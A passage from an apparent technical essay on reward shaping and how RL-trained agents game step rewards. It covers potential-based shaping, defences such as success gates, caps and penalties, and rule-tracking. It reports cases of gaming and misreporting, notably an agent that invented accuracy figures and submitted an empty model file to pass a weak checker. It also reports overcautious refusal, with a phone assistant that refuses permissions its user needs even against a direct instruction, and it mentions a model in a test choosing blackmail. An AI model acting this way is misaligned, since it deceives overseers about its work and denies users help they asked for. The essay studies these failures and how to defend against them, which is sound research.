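A designer can do something similar by hand, using the weights as shares of a fixed return. The designer can test any scoring table used this way by adding up the new rewards for each recorded run and comparing the total with the old one. The one-time privacy bonus fails this test because runs with a check gain 0.3 and runs without one gain nothing.

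Passing this test is not quite enough if the designer divides the return after the run ends. Many training methods credit an action only with the rewards that come after it. If the designer assigns three quarters of the final reward to an early privacy check, the final booking step gets credit for only a quarter of an outcome it may have decided. RUDDER avoids this problem because each step's reward depends only on the run up to that point.

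### Conditions that are easy to break

The requirement that the potential be zero at the end is easy to get wrong in code, because runs can end in several ways. Suppose steps carry no penalty, finishing the errand earns 1, the potential after a check is 1.2, and the program resets it to zero only when the agent finishes. An agent that checks and finishes gets 1.2 + 1 − 1.2 = 1. An agent that checks and then waits for the step limit gets 1.2, so the best policy is never to finish. Yi and Song (2026), in *HARNESSMDP*, state a form of the theorem that covers this case. Their potential may depend on the step number as well as the state, and it must be zero at the last permitted step.

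Even a correct potential can make finishing look bad to an agent that is still learning. In the same example, with the reset done properly, the reward for the final step is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. The total reward still favours finishing at least as much as it did before shaping, but the immediate reward discourages it. For this reason, *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026), which trains simulated robots, caps the potential at 0.9 in tasks where the reward for reaching the goal is 1.

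Leaving out γ also breaks the guarantee when the agent discounts later rewards. Suppose the potential is 0.3 while tracking is off and 0 while it is on, and the designer gives a bonus of Φ(s′) − Φ(s) instead of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). With γ = 0.99, an agent gains 0.3 by turning tracking off and loses a discounted 0.297 by turning it back on one step later. The net gain of 0.003 per round matters only if the penalty for each step is close to zero, but no potential-based bonus would allow it. The two formulas are the same when γ = 1.

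Designers may also want to revise the potential during training. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that this leaves the best behaviour unchanged if the amount deducted when the assistant leaves a state equals the potential it received on arrival. If the assistant receives 0.3 on reaching a state and an updated model assigns that state 0.1 by the time the assistant leaves, only 0.1 is deducted and the assistant keeps an unearned 0.2. Müller and Kudenko, who rely on the 2012 result, recompute all stored rewards each time they update the potential, so that both terms in every stored bonus come from the same version.

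### What a potential does in finite training

The theorem concerns the best policies, not the policy that an agent reaches after a limited amount of training. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, gives the clearest account of what a potential does in the meantime. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows each action in each state, and corrects it after every step. Wiewiora compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with all its estimates raised by Φ(s). After a step with reward r, the second learner corrects its estimate in proportion to

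$$r + \gamma\max_{a'}\big[Q(s',a')+\Phi(s')\big] - \big[Q(s,a)+\Phi(s)\big]$$

where Q stands for the estimates without the added potential. Moving the potentials to the front gives r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the shaped reward, followed by the first learner's own terms. Given the same experience, the two learners therefore make identical corrections. They also choose actions in the same way, because Φ(s) raises the estimates of all actions in a state equally and the usual selection rules depend only on differences.

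So for Q-learning and its relatives, a potential is an initial estimate of how good each state is, which the agent gradually revises with experience. A good estimate saves a lot of time. Klassen notes that a potential equal to the true value of each state would make every state worth zero under the best policy, leaving very little to learn. A bad estimate can make learning much slower. Wiewiora cites earlier work showing that an agent whose estimates are below the true values may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to reach the goal even once. If the estimates are sufficiently optimistic and actions have predictable results, the time is polynomial. The guarantee is the same in both cases, but the designer may run out of computing time before the agent learns the best policy.

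A potential can have no effect in GRPO, which compares each attempt's total reward with its group's average. If there is no discounting and the potential is zero at the end, shaping lowers every attempt's total by the same Φ(s₀), and subtracting the average removes the change. If the method also gives every step of an attempt the same credit, the updates are the same as without shaping. An apparent improvement is then probably noise or a sign that the designer has broken one of these conditions. A potential can help only if the method gives credit to individual steps.

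### Turning arbitrary advice into a potential

People find it natural to give advice about actions ("check the settings before you book") and much harder to give each state a number. In 2015, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, proposed a method to convert any reward function into a potential without losing the guarantee. The agent learns a second set of estimates, Φ(s, a), as if the advice were a cost. Once these settle, they satisfy, on average,

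$$\Phi(s,a) = -R_{\text{advice}}(s,a) + \gamma\Phi(s',a')$$

The shaping reward γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) then equals the advice, so the agent receives the advised bonuses in potential-based form.

The necessity result gives reason to doubt this one, because if the agent receives an arbitrary bonus, that bonus should change the best policy in some environment. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the mistake. This potential depends on the action as well as the state, so it shifts the estimates for different actions by different amounts, and the agent has to undo the shift when it chooses an action. Harutyunyan and colleagues corrected for the potential's initial value, which they set to zero, so in practice they made no correction. They should have corrected for its current value, which changes as the potential is learned.

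Behboudian and colleagues confirmed the flaw in a two-by-two grid, where reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and the advice added a reward of 1 for moving away from it. The agent using the original method never settled on the best route, even with more exploration. It did find the best route when it corrected for the current potential, but it then learned more slowly from good advice than an agent with no advice. Positive advice keeps lowering the potential, so the correction subtracts more from the advised actions than the earlier shaping rewards had added.

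Their alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping, leaves the reward alone and uses the advice to bias the agent's choice of actions. The bias shrinks to zero over a set number of episodes. In their tests, the agent recovered from bad advice and learned faster with good advice, including on a larger grid and in a pole-balancing task. The comparison slightly favours the method because they chose the number of episodes to suit the advice. On the small grid, they used 5 for bad advice and 50 for good. A designer who does not know how good the advice is would have to guess the number.

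Fading out hand-specified weights is still reasonable if they are meant only as a learning aid. But fading cannot teach a lasting preference either, because the weights have no influence once they have faded out.

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) extend potential-based shaping to intrinsic motivation, where bonuses, such as those for novelty, depend on more than the current state. The functions that produce these bonuses are often still in training.

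### Potentials for language-model agents

Yi and Song apply the theory to a harness, the program around a language model that decides whether the agent should next retrieve information, draft an answer, check it, revise it or submit it. They prove that a bonus for checking can change the best policy. In their one-step example, submitting succeeds and earns a reward of 1, while checking fails, so any checking bonus above 1 makes checking the better choice. They also prove that potentials leave the best policy unchanged, but they do not use any. They train the harness on recorded runs, using only the quality of the final result, and let it learn when checking helps.

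They compare the learned harness with one that must always check before submitting, which is roughly what a large enough one-time bonus would produce. Across eight settings, compulsory checking changed accuracy by between −2.3 and +0.3 percentage points relative to the original harness. The learned harness improved accuracy by 18.2 points on a retail customer-service test, 13.2 on a database test and 10.0 on coding, and changed it by between −1.3 and +2.6 points on the others. It checked in only 6% to 18% of runs.

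This is decent evidence that always checking adds little in these tasks, but weaker evidence that the learned harness checks at the right times. On the retail test, it checked in 17.2% of runs. If only those runs had improved, they would have needed to gain an average of about 106 points on a 100-point scale, so something else must account for part of the improvement. Each setting also has only 20 test tasks. In coding, the scoring rubric includes checking, so the training reward still included some bonus for it.

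Müller and Kudenko build the potential from a model's judgements. They show a small vision-language model pairs of images from a robot's attempts and ask which is closer to the goal. As in preference training, they fit a score to the answers with the Bradley-Terry model, but they use the score as the potential instead of as the reward. Wrong answers can then slow learning but can't change which policies are best, so they can use a small, cheap model, which would not be safe if its preferences defined the task. They report faster learning on two sets of simulated manipulation tasks, with larger gains where the model's answers were more accurate.

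Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, propose a similar scheme in which a language model divides a task into subgoals and rates progress on the current one from 0 to 1. The potential Φ(s, g) is that rating for subgoal g, multiplied by a constant c. They argue that the best policies stay the same however wrong the ratings are. This holds while the subgoal stays the same, but their formula breaks the cancellation when it changes. The bonus for each step is

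$$\gamma\Phi(s', g) - \Phi(s, g)$$

with the old subgoal g in both terms. If the agent completes g on this step and moves on to g′, the next bonus subtracts Φ(s′, g′) instead of Φ(s′, g). The rating for the completed subgoal is close to 1 and the rating for the new one is probably close to 0, so the agent keeps about c for each subgoal it completes. Using the new subgoal in the first term would repair the formula.

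Their numerical test could not reveal this problem because its three-state environment had no subgoals. The test also left the final state with a non-zero potential. With a potential of 1 everywhere, they report a shaped value of 0.71 for the best policy, whereas the theorem's constant shift would give 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. The best policy stayed the best because the final state's potential rewarded finishing, which was already the best thing to do. A final potential of −2 would have made it better never to finish. They switched the shaping off in their one training experiment to save computing time, so how it would work in practice is still unknown.

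The error matters most when the agent can influence its list of subgoals. In Hounwanou and colleagues' design, the language model writes a new plan at regular intervals and can also write one when the agent gets stuck. If an agent undoes a completed subgoal and the new plan includes it again, the agent can earn the bonus again.

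## How agents game weighted steps

An agent that undoes a completed subgoal to earn the bonus again is maximising the reward it was given, but not doing what the designer wanted. To define this exactly, let U(τ) be the value of a run under the intended preference and B(τ) the credit that the run collects from scored steps. Training that moves the agent from policy π to policy π′ has produced *proxy gaming* if

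$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[B] > \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[B] \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[U] \le \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]$$

and the extra credit is the reason training favoured the change. The last condition excludes an agent that gets worse because its updates are unstable and happens to collect more credit along the way. The definition also depends on knowing U. A phone assistant that refuses more permissions after training is gaming its weights only if the user gains nothing from the extra refusals.

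An agent can *repeat a rewarded step*, for example by turning location access back on so that it can refuse it again. It can also *prolong the task* to collect more reward. If every new screen is rewarded, it can do this by wandering through an app, without repeating any step. Or it can perform a step *in name only*, for example by opening the privacy settings and closing them without reading or changing anything. Designers can detect repetition by counting the rewarded steps per run, and prolonging by checking the length of successful runs. An empty step may affect neither number, so they also have to look at what the step achieved.

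### The bicycle and the soccer robot

In the best-known early case, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal, as described in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they explain that their first reward function rewarded the agent for getting closer to the goal but did not penalise it for moving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned reward on the part of each circle that approached the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

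Klassen reduces the problem to a row of a few positions, where the agent loses 1 point for every move, gains 3 for each move towards the goal, and gains 100 for arriving. Moving forward and then back gains 1 point in total, so without a time limit the agent gets more points by going back and forth forever than by arriving. Deducting 3 points for each move away from the goal, as potential-based shaping would, turns that gain of 1 into a loss of 2.

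Ng and colleagues trace such "bugs" to bonuses that aren't potential-based. They also describe a soccer-playing robot whose designers, David Andre and Astro Teller, rewarded it for touching the ball because possession matters in soccer. The robot learned to stay next to the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible.

In both cases, the designers rewarded something that good performance involves. A cyclist heading for a goal rides towards it, and a good soccer player touches the ball. But the connection held only for the kinds of behaviour the designers had in mind, and behaviour they had not considered earned the highest reward.

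### Capability and training method

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) examined whether more capable agents exploit flawed rewards more. It used four simulated environments, including traffic control and pandemic policy, with nine deliberately flawed rewards, some of which had the right terms but the wrong relative weights. Agents with larger networks or longer training often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one, and in some cases their behaviour changed abruptly past a certain level of capability. The agents were not language models, and the weights applied to quantities such as acceleration, not to individual steps. Still, the results suggest that a scoring table that worked with a small model may not work with a larger one.

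Later work on language models suggests that the training method matters as well as capability. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks that they could complete honestly or by a shortcut. The share of tasks on which a model took a shortcut ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% (25 of 180) for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model. The share was 0.6% (1 of 180) for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model but was then trained mainly by imitation. The difference is too large to be noise, but the two models differ in all their training after the base model, so reinforcement learning may not account for all of it.

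In one of Thaman's examples, an agent completed a step in name only. The task was to prepare data, select features, split the data, train a model and evaluate it. The agent, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, read the script that would check its submission and found that the script never loaded the trained model. It then made up plausible accuracy figures and submitted an empty model file. In its written reasoning, it described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints".

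Thaman calls this "sequence manipulation" and reserves "proxy gaming" for tricks such as exploiting a parser or a self-reported score. The benchmark tests finished models, none of which Thaman trained on step weights. It therefore shows how readily some agents fake a step when the check is weak, but it doesn't measure how often step weights cause them to do so.

### A search agent rewarded for good habits

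Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a more direct test of step rewards. The agent was a 4-billion-parameter model that answered questions by searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia. With correctness as the only reward, it could do well by guessing from memory, so Verma added four terms for good search behaviour:

$$R = F_1 + w_g\,\text{grounding} - w_c\,\text{cost} - w_r\,\text{redundancy} - w_a\,\text{invalid calls}$$

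F₁ measures the word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Grounding measures how well the retrieved passages support the words of the answer. The other terms penalise the number of searches, near-identical queries and malformed tool calls.

After 500 training updates, the agent gave exactly the right answer to about 26.8% of held-out questions. After 1,000 updates, its training score had risen to about 0.50 and its grounding score was about 88%, but its accuracy had fallen to 19.9%. The run collapsed around update 1,302, producing outputs so long that the system cut them off. Verma doubled the length limit, but the run collapsed again at update 1,416, so the limit was not the underlying cause.

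Verma's figures show only about one query per question at update 1,000. The agent may have searched once and built its answer from whatever came back. This seems more likely than Verma's explanation that it had learned to search a lot and produce grounded-looking citations because this was easier than being right. A wrong answer copied from a passage still earns the grounding reward, and searching only once keeps the search penalty low. However, some questions require the agent to look up one fact before it can search for the next. If a second search adds a penalty of 0.1 and raises the expected F₁ by 0.05, the agent can expect a higher reward for stopping after the first search, although the user would want the second.

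The fall in accuracy between updates 500 and 1,000 fits the definition of proxy gaming. The collapse at update 1,302 doesn't clearly fit, because the training score fell too. Verma treats the two as one failure, but the repair suggests they had partly separate causes.

### The correctness gate

Verma's repair was to multiply the four behavioural terms by a number that depends on the correctness of the answer:

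$$R = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\,\big(w_g\,\text{grounding} - w_c\,\text{cost} - w_r\,\text{redundancy} - w_a\,\text{invalid calls}\big)$$

The multiplier is 0 for a completely wrong answer, so such an answer earns nothing for grounding. It is 0.31 for F₁ = 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Unlike an all-or-nothing gate, this smooth gate still gives a partly correct answer some credit for good search behaviour. Verma prefers it partly because it keeps the reward differentiable, but that is not a strong reason, since this kind of training never differentiates the reward.

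Verma reports that the gate stopped the gaming. In a later comparison, a version with the plain sum did worse and declined, so the gate seems to have protected accuracy. That version did not collapse, probably because Verma had by then added Clip-Cov, a change to the training algorithm that keeps the policy from becoming too predictable.

It is less clear how much the gate improved accuracy. The best gated agent scored 30.8% in one large evaluation and 23.1% in another, and Verma has not resolved the discrepancy. The ungated agent's 26.8% at update 500 lies between these figures. The results support the claim that the gate prevents a decline, but they don't show that a gated agent is better than an ungated one whose training stops early.

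### Searches that earned nothing

Verma also trained a version of the agent on F₁ alone. It made many more searches than it needed, often with nearly identical queries, and its answers did not improve. Verma stopped the run around update 600.

This version had no step bonuses, so it was not gaming a weight. Extra searches carried no penalty and occasionally helped, which was apparently enough to reinforce the habit. A designer who removes all step rewards to prevent gaming may therefore still get an agent that prolongs its tasks.

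Verma attributes the excess searches to the lack of a penalty on the number of searches. That is plausible, but this run had removed all four behavioural terms at once. Verma also started a run that removed only the cost term, but paused it after about 250 updates, too early to settle the question.

### The software agent that looked busy

Verma's other agent was a 14-billion-parameter model that typed commands to try to fix real bugs from about 280 software project issues. At first it was rewarded only for passing the project's tests. It almost never did, and within 30 updates its outputs had shrunk to about four tokens. Verma then made several changes, including adding rewards for output length, running commands, producing output and editing files. These rewards gave failed attempts different scores, so the agent could learn even when every attempt failed.

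The last of these runs stayed stable for 146 updates, but only about 5% of attempts passed any test. Verma concludes that the activity rewards had taught the agent to make more edits and run more tests without fixing more bugs.

The average reward only partly supports this conclusion. It was 0.196 at update 16 and 0.181 at update 146, so the agent did not learn to collect more reward overall. It may have been busy from the start and had no reason to change. The run is good evidence that rewarding activity did not teach the agent to repair software, but weaker evidence that the agent learned to game the reward.

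### One-time and repeated bonuses

Designers often reward progress instead of activity, for example by giving a bonus when an agent picks up a key it will need later. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studied such bonuses in small grid worlds and simulated robot tasks. A language model wrote the reward function, and a separate agent trained on it.

They distinguish one-time milestone bonuses, which can't accumulate, from bonuses the agent can earn at every step, which can favour longer runs and later endings. The distinction is theoretical, and they do not test the two kinds of bonus against each other. Their audit of the generated rewards did find that "reward flooding", in which step rewards swamp the reward for the task, was one of the two most common failures.

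Their results also show that step rewards are not always worth the risk. In a task where the agent has to cross a gap in a field of lava, agents succeeded 64.4% of the time with no added rewards and 38.2% with the language model's first attempt at them. In a harder task, which involves finding a key, opening a door and reaching a goal, agents succeeded only 2.3% of the time without added rewards and 97.6% after the language model had revised its reward function using diagnostics from short training runs. The added rewards were most useful where the agent would otherwise almost never have reached the goal.

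One of the diagnostics flags a reward function if the agent's average reward is above 0.5 but it succeeds less than 20% of the time. This can detect an agent that collects bonuses and never finishes the task, but not one that collects unnecessary bonuses before finishing.

### Three defences on the same errand

Designers commonly defend against gaming by giving step bonuses only if the task succeeds, capping how many times a step can earn a bonus, or using penalties instead of bonuses. Each defence still allows some gaming, as the invented errand from earlier shows. Finishing the errand adds 1 to the reward, and each step subtracts 0.1. The errand takes four steps, and a privacy check takes two more.

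In the first two columns below, a check earns 0.3. In the last column, a check earns nothing, but the agent loses 0.3 if it finishes without one. An "empty check" means opening the settings and leaving at once, which takes one step and counts as a check. The limit is 50 steps.

| Behaviour | Bonus paid only on success | Bonus capped at one | Penalty for not checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish without checking | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
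| Check once, then finish | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Make one empty check, then finish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Check 23 times, then finish | 2.9 | −3.7 | −4.0 |
| Check 25 times, never finish | −5.0 | −4.7 | −5.0 |

Rewarding the agent only on success stops it from checking endlessly, but it can still score far higher by checking 23 times and finishing at the last moment than by checking once. A cap or a penalty removes the reason to repeat the check, but an empty check then scores best in both columns.

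The last two columns differ by exactly 0.3 in every row, so replacing a capped bonus with a penalty doesn't change how these behaviours rank. The change does matter if the agent can give up, because the penalty makes finishing without a check less attractive relative to giving up.

None of the three defences deals with the empty check, because they all rely on the same record of whether a check took place. For web agents, Verma recommends rewarding progress only when a program can confirm it from the page's state. For example, a form field must contain the correct value, not just have been clicked. The phone assistant's designer could similarly inspect the permissions at the end of the errand instead of counting visits to the settings. An agent can still game this if the program inspects the wrong thing, or if the app collects the user's location before the agent turns access off.

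### What a success gate still allows

A gate is only as reliable as its test of success. In Thaman's example, the submission passed the automatic checks with an empty model file, so a gate based on those checks would have credited all five steps of the task.

A gate can also remove penalties that the designer meant to keep. In Verma's formula, an answer with F₁ = 0 earns 0 whether the agent made one search or twenty. On questions it is unlikely to get right, the agent has no reason to search less or avoid malformed calls. Verma later corrects this for web agents by advising that penalties for loops, invalid actions and unsafe behaviour apply whether or not the task succeeds, and that only extras such as efficiency be gated.

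The gate also limits guidance when an agent rarely succeeds. If 5% of attempts succeed and the successes are spread evenly, about two thirds of groups of eight attempts contain no success. A strict gate gives no step bonuses in those groups, even though the agent needs guidance most there. Verma suggests a softer gate early in training, but this also brings back some opportunity for gaming.

### What a cap still allows

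In *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained agents to make an iron pickaxe in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools. The agents earned points for twelve kinds of event, each with a cap per attempt.

| Event | Points each | Maximum paid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine a log | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Craft planks | 2 | 3 | 6 |
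| Craft a crafting table | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Open the crafting table | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Craft a stick | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Craft a wooden pickaxe | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Mine cobblestone | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Craft a stone pickaxe | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Craft a furnace | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Mine iron ore | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Smelt an iron ingot | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| Craft the iron pickaxe | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Total | | | 140 |

The caps stop agents from earning endless points by chopping logs, and several match what the task requires. For example, the iron pickaxe needs three ingots, and the agents earn points for exactly three. The game also confirms each event, so an agent cannot earn points just by writing that it has made a furnace.

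An agent can earn 110 of the 140 points without making the iron pickaxe, so the average score is a poor measure of how often agents reach the goal. The group of three agents that Xu and colleagues trained averaged 41.5 points in unfamiliar worlds, against 20.3 for a single agent. An agent can earn 40 points from the events up to and including cobblestone, without making even a stone pickaxe. The higher average does show progress through the game, but a designer who cared only about iron pickaxes would have to count them separately.

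Gaming the step weights probably isn't a serious problem in Minecraft, because the agent has to do most of the rewarded steps anyway to reach the goal. But an assistant can book a table without doing any privacy checks, so capping the bonus at one check effectively sets a quota of one check per errand. If the cap applies to each errand, an agent that can split an errand in two can collect the bonus twice.

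### What penalties still allow

*Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) describes how step rewards can encourage agents to imitate a step without doing the work. The system trains agents that write software and use a computer's command line. It divides each attempt into stages, such as finding the cause of a bug and testing the repair, and checks whether each stage achieved its purpose. Programs make some of these judgments and a language model makes the rest. If a stage requires repeated attempts to fix and retest something, the agent may learn to run the same test command several times, which can mislead the language model into approving the stage.

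The defence is a list of forbidden patterns that a program can detect, including consecutive repetitions and commands that do nothing. A forbidden call lowers the reward for that step, but no call can raise it through this check, so the agent cannot use the check to accumulate credit.

| Attempt | Stage | Ordinary call | Forbidden call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Approved | 1.5 | −1 |
| Succeeds | Not approved | 0.5 | −1 |
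| Fails | Approved | −0.8 | −1 |
| Fails | Not approved | −1.2 | −1.2 |

In a successful attempt, a forbidden call carries a severe penalty of 1.5 or 2.5. In a failed attempt, the penalty is only 0.2 if the model approved the stage and zero if it did not. The stage rewards and penalties also apply only to tasks that the agent either always fails or completes successfully at least 75% of the time. For all other tasks, training uses only the final outcome, which removes both the incentive for rituals and the penalty for them.

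Wang, Friedland and colleagues also keep the stage reward small, at 0.2 in failed attempts and 0.5 in successful ones. But the training method then subtracts the average reward for the stage and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose every attempt at a task fails and the language model approves the stage for half of the steps. With no forbidden calls, the rewards are −0.8 and −1.2. Their average is −1 and their standard deviation is 0.2, so they become +1 and −1. A stage reward of 0.02 or 20 would produce the same values. Keeping the reward small therefore gives no protection when every attempt fails, and in that case the agent can improve its score only by misleading the language model.

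The larger trained model solved 77.3% of the tasks in TerminalBench-2.1, a test of command-line work. Across three benchmarks, the trained models outscored the models they started from by an average of 9.89%. These results reflect the whole system, so they don't show whether the penalties in particular helped.

Penalties also require the designer to anticipate each trick. A rule against consecutive repetition does not by itself catch an agent that alternates between two useless commands. If penalties are too large, the agent may do best by giving up. Suppose the phone assistant loses 0.1 for each step and 0.3 for each permission it grants, and a four-step errand needs four permissions. Completing the errand scores 1 − 0.4 − 1.2 = −0.6, while giving up after one step without granting any permissions scores −0.1.

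### Why offline preference training differs

Most of these loops depend on online training, because an agent that learns from fixed recordings cannot discover them. DPO can make a recorded refusal more likely, but it cannot credit a second refusal that isn't in the recording.

The weights can still exaggerate what is in the preferred runs. If annotators always label a scored action the same way, the policy keeps moving in that direction until training ends. The agent may also pick up incidental features of the scored actions. When a phone agent writes each step as a sentence, every word has a log-ratio, and the weight multiplies all of them. If the annotators who refuse permissions also tend to write longer explanations or take a detour through the settings, the agent may learn these habits along with the refusals. The rise in risky actions under TIPO could be a related effect of training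 that concentrated on scored behaviour at the expense of the rest.

An agent trained offline can also get into a loop during use. For example, an app might respond to every refusal by asking again, and the agent might keep refusing. This can annoy the user just as much as a loop learned online, but no further training reinforces it.

The protection comes from the fixed recordings and the source of the labels, not from the DPO loss. Suppose a designer runs DPO online and uses the scoring table to pick the better of two new runs. A run with three refusals will then beat a run with one, and training will reinforce whatever produced the extra refusals. If users pick the better run instead, they will probably reject the one with the pointless repetition, and training will discourage it. Some offline methods offer less protection than DPO because they estimate the future reward of each state, which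 can lead them to combine parts of different recordings into a loop that appears in none of them.

The risk is greatest when a designer trains a model offline with a scoring table and then uses the same scores as rewards online. Training in stages is common. Verma, for example, describes a web agent trained first by imitation, then with DPO, then online. Offline, a high score for refusing permissions affects only how strongly the agent learns from recorded refusals, but online the agent earns that score each time it refuses.

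Suppose an agent makes four attempts at a booking and all four succeed, earning 1 each. Three attempts include one refusal each, and the fourth includes three because the agent happened to reopen the permissions dialog. With a bonus of 0.2 per refusal, the totals are 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 and 1.6. The average is 1.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.17. GRPO normally divides each attempt's difference from the average by the standard deviation, so the fourth attempt gets an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6. The booking reward doesn't affect this comparison because all four attempts earned it. The incentive to game the bonus can therefore be strongest once the agent reliably completes the task.

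The offline stage may speed this up. An agent that already refuses almost every request has learned the rewarded action and only needs to find a way to trigger more requests. This prediction is based on how the two training stages work, and testing it would require training the same agent online with and without the offline stage. A designer can reduce the risk by shifting the scores so that refusing earns 0 and granting access earns a negative score, but the agent may then learn to avoid apps that ask for permissions, including those the user needs.

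## Agents that follow the scored rule and miss its purpose

An agent can refuse a permission its user needs even when refusing earns it no bonus. Suppose the phone assistant learned offline from recordings in which careful users refuse location access, and its user now wants walking directions from a map app. The app asks for the user's location, the assistant refuses, and the app can't show the way. The assistant's training is over, so it gets no bonus for this. It refuses because it learned to refuse when the dialog appears, without learning why careful users did so.

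This is *rule-tracking*, which means performing the scored action wherever its surface cue appears, including where its purpose is absent. Let a be the scored action, c the presence of its cue, and g a situation in which the action serves its purpose. Two probabilities then describe the agent:

$$P(a \mid c, g) \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(a \mid c, \text{not } g)$$

An agent that follows the rule's purpose might refuse 95% of requests when refusing protects the user and 5% when refusing only gets in the way. An agent that follows only the scored rule might refuse 95% in both cases. An incompetent agent, which often taps the wrong button, might refuse 50% in both. A designer who tests only cases where refusing protects the user can spot the incompetent agent but can't tell the other two apart.

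Both proxy gaming and rule-tracking can lead an agent to make pointless privacy checks. An agent trained with the one-time bonus makes them because training rewarded them, whereas a rule-tracking agent makes them even though its training never did. Removing the bonus and training further should stop the gaming, but this fix doesn't apply to rule-tracking, which involves no bonus.

### Why weights might teach the rule

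The case for expecting rule-tracking from hand-specified weights has four parts:

1. Step weights concentrate learning on a few types of action.
2. In the training tasks, those actions nearly always serve their purpose.
3. Training gives the model no reason to prefer the purpose to the rule.
4. In new tasks where the two come apart, the agent's behaviour therefore depends on which one the model picked up.

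This argument shows only that training could produce an agent that follows the scored rule and misses its purpose, not that it will. Each part of the argument also faces a reasonable objection.

Concentrating weight on refusals can make the purpose harder to learn, even though the recordings contain the same refusals under equal weights, because it reduces the influence of everything else in the recordings. Suppose each careful run contains a refusal and a guest booking, which the scoring table does not list. "Refuse location requests" and "share as little as possible" predict the refusal equally well, but the guest booking has a probability of 0.9 if the user wants to share little and 0.5 if the user only refuses location requests. After ten such runs, an ideal learner that started with even odds would favour the purpose by 1.8¹⁰, or about 357 to 1. A weight that multiplies the loss on a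 step acts like an exponent on that step's likelihood ratio, so a weight of 0.1 on the guest bookings reduces the odds to 1.8 to 1, and a weight of 0 leaves them even. Neural networks are not ideal learners, and an earlier imitation stage may already have taught the model to book as a guest, so this example shows only the direction of the effect.

The claim that scored actions nearly always serve their purpose is also doubtful, because real recordings contain exceptions, such as the delivery app that can't find the address without the user's location. These exceptions could teach a model when refusing makes sense, but TIPO's clipping discards them, so following the rule serves its purpose more often in the weighted data than in the recordings. Annotators who play personas by written rules, as in the study by Lin and colleagues, probably produce few exceptions.

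The most serious objection is that a pretrained model may already understand the rule's purpose. It has read many explanations of why people refuse location access, and strengthening that existing concept in training may be easier than building a new habit. This is a good reason not to expect models to learn the rule instead of its purpose in every case. However, the model has also read plenty of advice to deny all permissions, so the rule is just as familiar. A model that understands a purpose may also fail to act on it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, quotes the reasoning of a model in a fictional test that acknowledged its plan could count as blackmail and chose it anyway.

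Finally, an agent may not fully learn either the rule or its purpose. It might refuse location access in map apps that resemble the recordings and grant it in others. The rate of such failures then depends on how often exceptions occur and how often the agent mishandles them. If 2% of errands are exceptions and the agent mishandles 80% of them, 1.6% of errands go wrong. A test on 27 randomly chosen errands would show no such failure about 65% of the time.

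### Four errands that separate rule and purpose

Suppose the phone assistant was trained with a table that gives high scores to refusing location access, logging out and turning off certain kinds of tracking, and that its user cares about privacy. In the following invented errands, the table's rules conflict with the user's wishes.

| Errand | Rule-tracking agent | Purpose-following agent |
|---|---|---|
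| A map app needs the user's location to give directions | Refuses, and the errand fails | Grants access while the app is in use |
| The user shares a tablet with a relative who doesn't know the password | Logs out and locks the relative out | Stays logged in, or asks the user first |
| A booking app has a new setting, missing from the table, that tells advertisers which restaurants the user visits | Leaves the setting on | Turns the setting off |
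| The user asks the assistant to share their location with the restaurant, just for tonight | Refuses as usual | Grants access for this booking only |

In the map app, refusing to share the user's location prevents the agent from completing the task the user asked for. However, the task's purpose does not determine every detail. Some users would rather enter a nearby street than share their exact position, and an agent that follows the purpose might offer that option.

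The shared tablet case is harder to judge because logging out still gives the user some privacy, since the relative could otherwise see the booking. But logging out now also causes a problem for someone else, which a privacy score doesn't measure. If nothing in the agent's input shows that the relative uses the tablet, logging out is a reasonable mistake and not evidence that the agent is following the rule at the expense of its purpose.

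With the new tracking setting, the agent does too little instead of too much, because it fails to turn the setting off. General incompetence doesn't explain this failure, since the same agent reliably turns off every kind of tracking in the table. It has learned which settings to turn off without learning what they have in common.

An exception the user requests takes the least understanding, because the user has said what to do. An agent that still refuses access has learned the rule so firmly that it overrides a direct instruction. Granting access may only show that the agent follows instructions well. If it also grants access on the next errand, it has treated a one-time exception as a change of policy.

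An agent that had merely become less cautious would handle the map, the tablet and the exception correctly and fail only on the new setting. Success on any one errand is therefore weak evidence that an agent understands what its user wants.

### The agent that ran past the coin

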